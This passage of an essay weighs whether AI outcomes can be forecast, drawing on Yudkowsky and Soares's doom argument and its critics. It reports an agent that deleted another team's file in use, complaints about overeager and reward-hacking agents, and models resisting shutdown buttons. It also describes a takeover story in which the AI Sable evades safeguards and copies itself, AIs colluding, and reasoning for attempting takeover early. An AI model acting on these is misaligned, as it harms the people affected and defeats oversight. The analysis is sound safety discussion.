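An agent may also do what the user asked and still produce a bad result. Faisal describes an agent in Gray Swan's tests that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. Gray Swan counts this as cheating because the agent crossed a boundary. But the agent did free up the space, so a forecast based on the request would have been correct.

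A request usually fixes very few features of the result. Suppose people care about twenty other things, each of which can turn out well or badly, such as whether a particular file survives or whether somebody gets a warning. There are then 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways for the task to succeed, and only one of them is good in every respect. If the agent is indifferent between them, knowing that it has high optimization power doesn't help us predict which one will happen. We can predict only that the result will be in the small part of all possible outcomes where the task succeeds.

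Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* uses a language model to sort 3,607 public complaints about AI agents' behavior outside tests. Far more of the complaints are about agents doing too much than about agents cheating a check. The model labeled 43.4% of them "overeagerness" and 17.2% "destructive actions", but only 6.0% "reward hacking". A complaint can have several labels, nobody has verified the reports, and people seldom post about an agent that worked normally, so the figures don't show how often agents cause damage.

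Writers on AI safety have long worried about this. Mazeika and colleagues recall the standard example of an AI that has to make dinner, finds nothing in the fridge and cooks the family cat. They note that such concerns became less prominent as language models learned a lot of common sense in training. A current model surely knows that people don't want to eat their pets, which is an advantage over a chess program, whose goal covers only the game. But the agent in the storage test could presumably have worked out that a team would miss its file. For the fourth condition to hold, the agent has to care about the unstated wishes as well as know them.

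Users can add constraints to a request, such as telling the agent not to delete anything in use. This works for side effects somebody has thought of. The rest are harder to foresee when the agent is more capable, because it can reach the goal by routes the user didn't know existed.

### An answer that many experts did not expect

Some goals don't settle the important part of the result, even when there are no side effects. A mathematical question is the clearest case, because people want only a correct answer and a proof.

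A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two grids with n rows and n columns by the school method takes about n³ operations, and cleverer methods take fewer. The *exponent of matrix multiplication* is the lowest power of n that any method can approach for very large grids. Over several decades, researchers had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true value to be 2. It turned out to be 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated method that reaches this exponent, and outside researchers have since re-proved that result. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better.

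Someone who had known a few months earlier that a very capable system would work on this problem, and had trusted it to succeed, could have predicted that it would produce the right exponent with a proof. That prediction would not have included the exponent's value, and anyone who also shared the common expectation would have predicted the wrong number. For a grid with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring constant factors, the expected exponent of 2 would mean a hundred million operations, while the correct exponent of 9/4 means a billion.

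Trust in the system could not have improved the guess. Someone who was 80% sure that the exponent was 2 should have been 80% sure that a perfectly reliable system would answer 2, since it would give whatever answer was true. Knowing the system's goal and ability lets the forecaster predict that the answer will be correct, but only the forecaster's own mathematics can help predict what it will be. The same applies to any goal that refers to something people don't yet know, such as the best treatment for a disease or what we would want if we knew more.

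A defender of the outcome claim can fairly reply that this uncertainty is about the mathematics, not the machine. Giving the system a different goal could not have made the exponent 2, but a more careful instruction might have protected the other team's file.

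## The 2025 forecast that a superintelligence would defeat humanity

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They do not claim to know what the machine would want, and nobody can yet identify the goal of even a current language model, if it has one.

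The book's online supplement supports the forecast with the example of Stockfish, which we can predict will win at chess without predicting its moves. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* extends this to the claim that smarter AIs will more predictably reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". But we know that Stockfish's goal is to win. If we don't know a superintelligence's goal, the chess argument supports only the prediction that it will achieve that goal.

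Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, lays out the further premises that lead from there to extinction:

1. Engineers grow a language model instead of crafting it, so nobody can tell from its numbers how it will behave.
2. Training a mind to succeed also trains it to want things, in the sense that Stockfish acts as if it wants to win.
3. What the machine wants will differ from what its trainers intended. Evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, and they ended up craving ice cream.
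4. Keeping people around would seldom be the best way to achieve these strange goals.
5. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.

If these premises are right, nobody can know the machine's goal beforehand, so one of the four conditions for the outcome claim is not met. The argument must rely instead on the premise that few goals would give the machine a reason to keep people around. That premise depends partly on instrumental convergence, since people use resources that the machine could use, and they might try to switch it off.

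### A forecast that requires little knowledge

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished blog posts from 2008 in which Yudkowsky called forecasts of this kind *antipredictions*. An antiprediction sounds bold but is only the claim that the result will fall outside some small region that has caught people's attention. Yudkowsky's example was a man who told a reporter that his chance of winning a new lottery was fifty-fifty, because he would either win or not. If there are ten million equally likely combinations, "you won't win" is right 99.99999% of the time, and you can say it without knowing anything about the draw.

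Yudkowsky and Soares consider a future full of flourishing people an unlikely outcome. In a passage quoted in Collier's *More Was Possible*, they write that a machine with alien purposes would no more happen to produce such a future than people would happen to build houses with a prime number of stones.

The comparison works only if training selects goals about as independently of people's interests as a lottery machine draws numbers. Kraus points out that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, test the results and make changes, whereas AI developers can do all three and need to sell a useful product. Collier adds that today's most capable models learned from human writing, and that their faults have mostly been easy for people to understand. Chatbots flatter users, for instance, because flattery keeps people talking.

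Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that many different motives would lead a machine to please its trainer, and that those motives would lead to different behavior once the machine had more options. That is possible, but counting the possible goals can't show how likely it is. The likelihood depends on which goals training tends to produce, as with Thorstad's objection to shuffling an agent's values.

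### From setting the goal to not building the machine

Collier recounts that Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence and soon turned to the problem of making one safe. In 2008 he still thought this problem was mainly mathematical. He told Hanson that a Friendly AI would have to modify itself a billion times without altering its final values. Its makers would also need "exactly the right terminal values", because missing or distorting a single one could turn utopia into dystopia. By April 2022 he had concluded that humanity would not solve the problem and that survival was unattainable.

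Yudkowsky and Soares still believe that a superintelligence's goal would determine the future, but they don't believe anyone can set that goal with present methods. The remaining choice is whether to build a superintelligence at all. They propose an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could result in superintelligence. Collier reports that they would ban anyone from owning more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring, while the largest training runs of 2025 used tens of thousands of chips.

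A vague forecast can support a policy as drastic as a ban on building superintelligence, because it is enough to know that the result would probably be terrible. The earlier programme required more foresight, since the makers of a Friendly AI had to know in some detail what their chosen goal would lead to.

Collier argues that the policy also depends on specific beliefs about how the danger will arise. A limit of eight chips makes the most sense if a single AI could improve its own code until it hardly needed more hardware, and if no other system could monitor or counter it. She thinks the forecast needs a *fast takeoff*, a sharp jump from below human ability to far above it, and that the book hardly defends this assumption. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff.

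### A world that is harder to read than a chessboard

In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee takes the prospect of superhuman AI seriously but doubts it would become powerful enough to kill everyone. In chess, both players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. But generals don't know what the enemy is about to do, and even brilliant scientists are regularly wrong about what an experiment will show. Lee therefore expects progress to depend heavily on slow, error-prone real-world tests.

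He also finds a tension in the book. Yudkowsky and Soares say that evolution is too complicated for anyone, however clever, to have predicted the peacock's tail. Yet they guess that a superintelligence would need less than a week to learn to design new forms of life.

AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* makes a related point about chaotic systems, in which tiny errors grow quickly. If an error in measuring such a system doubles every day, measuring it a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about ten days, because 2^10 = 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement adds another ten days. Greater intelligence therefore brings diminishing returns, although it may still help to predict the system's averages.

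A comment on LessWrong's copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replies that an intelligent agent needs to control events more than it needs to predict them. People can't forecast the weather far ahead, but they have found ways to cope with it. An expert pinball player keeps the ball in places where the flippers can still reach it. A comment on *You can’t predict a game of pinball* adds that if one flap of a butterfly's wings can cause a hurricane, another flap somewhere else could prevent one. Sensitivity to small changes makes a system hard to forecast, but it can also give great influence to an agent that knows which small changes to make.

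This reply also weakens Lee's point about the peacock. An engineer who can't predict where a falling rock will land may still design a bridge that stands, because she can choose a design whose behaviour she understands. The supplement's *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* similarly argues that when failures are expensive, as with satellites, people build things that don't rely too much on any one theory. It also cites Einstein as someone who learned a great deal from very little data.

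The pinball player still needs flippers, though, and an AI that wants to control events needs equipment and time. The messiness of the world doesn't rule out a superintelligence's victory, but it would probably make that victory take longer and require more visible work, which gives people more chance to interfere.

### Who starts with the resources

Lee also points out that chess players start with equal armies, so a small difference in skill can be decisive, whereas a rogue AI would start far behind governments and large companies. He mentions the scientists who helped the Allies win the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing were surely better physicists and mathematicians than Roosevelt and Churchill, but their discoveries made the two leaders more powerful, because only governments could mobilise the resources to use them.

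Yudkowsky and Soares expect superior technology to outweigh humanity's advantages, and compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. They also expect the machine to think thousands of times faster than people and to copy itself within minutes. But unlike the modern army, a new AI would have to acquire its weapons while its opponents controlled the factories. The odds games with Leela Chess Zero show how hard it is to guess how large a disadvantage skill can overcome.

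The book illustrates the threat with the story of an AI called Sable. Sable evades its safeguards, steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic before becoming a true superintelligence. Kraus notes that people could make each of these steps harder by tightening security or having cheap models monitor the AI.

Suppose a plan like Sable's has six obstacles, and the AI has an 80% chance of getting past each. Its chance of passing all six is 0.8^6, or 26%. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that blocking one plan only makes a clever agent try another, which is the point of forecasting the result instead of the route. With five independent plans of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is

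1 − (1 − 0.26)^5 ≈ 78%.

But that assumes the AI can fail four times and still try again. If its first failure leads people to shut it down, its chance of success stays at 26%. So the forecast depends on whether people notice a failed attempt and what they do next.

An AI might well try to defeat humanity even if it would probably fail. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model facing replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of winning now and would have a 60% chance in two years, but has only a 5% chance of still running then. Waiting gives it a 3% chance of winning, so it should act now, even though it will probably fail. This reasoning is weaker if the model expects its replacement to share its goals.

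Kraus thinks the story of Sable also underestimates how much the world would change before such a machine appeared. When training ends, Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. By late 2026, governments and companies routinely tested models for cheating, although those tests can miss a model that behaves well only when its input looks like a test.

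An AI also wouldn't have to be better than people at everything to win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a position where White has extra pieces but can't break through Black's defences. A beginner can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning for White until it searches far enough ahead to reach the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without progress. Stockfish still beats every human because such positions are rare. But KataGo's losses show that rarity can be unreliable protection, since an opponent that knows about a weakness can steer towards it.

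### Help from other AIs

A person can avoid losing to a chess engine by running a second copy and playing its moves. Lee thinks humanity could defend itself against a superintelligence in much the same way. He expects rival companies to match the first superhuman AI within months, and he expects that people will still be able to give copies of a model different goals. The outcome would then depend on whether the best AI is much smarter than humans advised by the second-best AI.

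How much the second-best AI helps depends on how far behind it is. If we borrow the Elo formula, a side rated 100 points lower can expect a score of 36%, but a side rated 800 points lower can expect only 1%. A slow takeoff would probably keep the gap small, and Collier says most AI safety researchers expect something closer to a slow takeoff than to a single machine's sudden rise.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the supplement that more AIs would not help if nobody could steer any of them. The AIs might make a deal with one another and leave people out. A comment on *Why not wait on AI risk* compares this to the European colonial powers, which competed and even fought each other but often reached settlements at the expense of their native allies.

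This is a serious objection to the idea that competition alone would protect people, but it assumes that nearly all the advisers are badly misaligned. Kraus argues that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. If some advisers reported what the others were planning, conspirators would have to work out which advisers to trust, and anything they used to establish trust might also help people monitor them.

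### When no agent is clearly the strongest

If Stockfish plays an identical copy of itself, knowing that both programs are designed to win doesn't help us predict which one will. The Elo formula gives each an expected score of 50%, and the most likely result is a draw, which is neither program's goal. Making both players stronger doesn't make the winner easier to predict. We can predict that an agent will achieve its goal only if it is strong enough to overcome its opposition, and two equal opponents can't both meet that condition.

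Outside chess, both sides can lose. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* warns that AIs could fail to reach a bargain, with catastrophic results, even if each one were aligned. Suppose two countries' AIs are dividing resources worth 100, and a fight would cost each side 20. Each AI serves its own country faithfully but believes it has an 80% chance of winning the whole amount. By its own estimate, fighting is therefore worth

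0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60.

Each AI refuses any offer below 60, but there is only 100 to divide, so they fight and end up with 60 between them. If each really has an even chance of winning, each would get only 30 on average by fighting, compared with 50 from an equal split. Somebody who knew both goals perfectly, but not what each AI believed about its chances of winning, could not predict the fight, and setting the goals correctly does not prevent it.

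The number of agents therefore affects both prediction and control. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that if one AI could rearrange all the world's resources, only the alignment programmed into it at its creation would matter. With many independent AIs trading under human laws, the institutions they inherited would matter too.

### Hanson's case for competition

Hanson made the strongest version of this argument in 2008. He thought the future would be either a *singleton*, a single power that decides everything, or a competition between several powers. In a competition, he argued, the strategies that perpetuate themselves best will tend to dominate, no matter what anybody originally wanted. A forecaster can therefore learn what future creatures will want by studying what competition selects for, without inspecting any of them.

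For example, suppose two AIs start with equal resources. One spends part of its income on human welfare and grows by 2% a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows by 3%. After 500 years, the second has about 130 times as much as the first. The first AI still has the goal its makers intended, but it controls less than 1% of their combined resources.

Hanson also expected competition to select for caution about risks that a whole lineage shares. Suppose that in each period a lineage has an equal chance of tripling its resources and of losing four-fifths of them. On average they grow by 60% a period, but only because a few lineages are extremely lucky. A typical run of twenty periods has ten of each result and leaves the lineage with

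3^10 × 0.2^10 = 0.6^10 ≈ 0.6%

of what it started with. A cautious lineage that grew by 10% each time would have nearly seven times its starting resources.

Carl Shulman, another participant in the debate, disagreed. He thought competition would favour creatures that valued a 1% chance of controlling everything as much as a guaranteed 1% share, and that such creatures might gamble on a war for the solar system. Hanson answered that there had never been a series of final battles through which evolution could select for that attitude. So even if competition makes future behaviour predictable, forecasters still have to agree on what it selects for.

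Yudkowsky mainly objected that competition would not last, because one AI would improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. Hanson doubted this, citing Douglas Engelbart, who had understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and whose team invented the mouse. Yet the team came nowhere near taking over the world, because good tools also require thousands of small insights from a large community. Similarly, a comment on Understanding AI quotes Lee as expecting a pluralistic and competitive economy much like the present one.

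Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether people would do well in such a future. Hanson expected AIs to respect some limited property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and thought that even a tiny share of so much wealth would be plenty for humans. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs would keep a legal system that served people, and thought a universe whose inhabitants shared few of our values would contain little that we valued. His doubt about the legal system resembles the comment about the colonial powers, and Hanson's answer to it depends on AIs being unable to make an agreement that protects only themselves.

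If Hanson is right, the goal of any one system affects the outcome less than the leverage claim suggests, but people have other ways to influence it. He suggested that rival projects share information, join together or buy shares in each other, so that the losers would have a stake in the winner's success. They would have to start doing this while the projects were still roughly equal.

### Correction after launch

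Even in their most optimistic scenario, Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect developers to get an AI's goals right on the first try. Developers would have to keep correcting those goals, and the AI would have the same reason to resist that Gandhi has to refuse the pill.

The supplement's *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* describes how researchers at MIRI tried to design an AI that would accept correction. In the simplest version, the AI follows instructions until somebody presses a button, at which point it shuts down. The obvious solution is to score the AI on how well it follows instructions if nobody presses the button, and on how cleanly it shuts down if somebody does. Suppose its expected score is 80 for following instructions and 60 for shutting down. It will then try to keep people away from the button. If a setback reduces the 80 to 40, shutting down will score higher, so the AI may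 frighten its user into pressing the button.

One can rescale the two scores so that the AI expects 80 either way and doesn't care which happens, but this works only until its prospects change again. Several mathematicians attended MIRI's workshops on the problem, and none found a good solution.

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reports that this kind of work was the main source of Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence that alignment is hard. The work is fairly weak evidence for so much confidence. They admit that the world has never put great effort into the problem, and today's language models don't have two separate scoring rules that somebody can swap. They reply that a difficulty in a simple model is unlikely to disappear in a more complicated system. They also think that intelligence and corrigibility conflict, because skill at getting around obstacles would also help an AI get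 around its safeguards.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, suggests making obedience to human correction an AI's only goal, so that no other goal gives it a reason to resist. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that essentially nobody had tested the idea in practice.

While people can still switch the AI off against its will, they can correct it whatever its goals are. Once it can prevent correction, they can correct it only if it lets them, and its makers must have given it that willingness beforehand. This supports part of the leverage claim, although that willingness is the only property the makers would have to get right at the start.

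Developers can also correct the next model instead of the one already running. Kraus describes the hope that each generation of AI will help make its successor safe. Yudkowsky and Soares object that safety methods might fail on the first AI able to kill everyone, since nobody could have tested them on such an AI before. That worry is greatest if ability jumps suddenly at that point, because earlier tests should be more informative if it rises gradually.

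### How confident the forecast can be

Misalignment comes in degrees, and some goals give an AI little reason to seize power, though in 2008 Yudkowsky thought that one wrong value could ruin the future. In the same debate he described *satisficers*, agents that want a good enough outcome rather than the best possible one. He thought they would take over the world only if they knew they would win or expected a serious threat to what they wanted. Such an AI could be badly flawed and still leave people alive.

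The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* states no exceptions, though Yudkowsky and Soares allow for miracles. In the supplement's *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say that people will die "with very high probability" unless the international community intervenes. When *The IABIED statement is not literally true* objected to the title, a commenter compared the objection to answering a warning about nuclear war by saying the missiles might all land in the ocean.

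The right probability is harder to settle. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Suppose this requires five things: somebody builds a superintelligence, ordinary training leaves it dangerous, further safety work fails, people don't stop it after a near miss, and it is able to defeat them. If each has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 0.9^5, or 59%. At 80% each, it is 33%. To reach 99.5%, each would need a chance of about 99.9%.

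Breaking a forecast into steps can also make it seem less likely than it is. Survival, too, requires several things to go right, because every project that builds a superintelligence would have to avoid disaster. If ten projects each had an independent 20% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Both calculations are only as good as the probabilities put into them, and nobody has a track record to base those on.

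By late 2026, several prominent researchers thought the danger was high but were less certain than Yudkowsky. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November. He saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to the Forbes Australia article *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell*. He worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

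Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but thought current models posed little risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected AI takeover and human extinction by default, but gave humanity a roughly 25–30% chance of reaching a better future through international agreements and democratic control over the machines' values.

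METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the misalignment of Anthropic's models had been low in July. It gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of safeguards or alignment training. That reason will weaken as the models improve.
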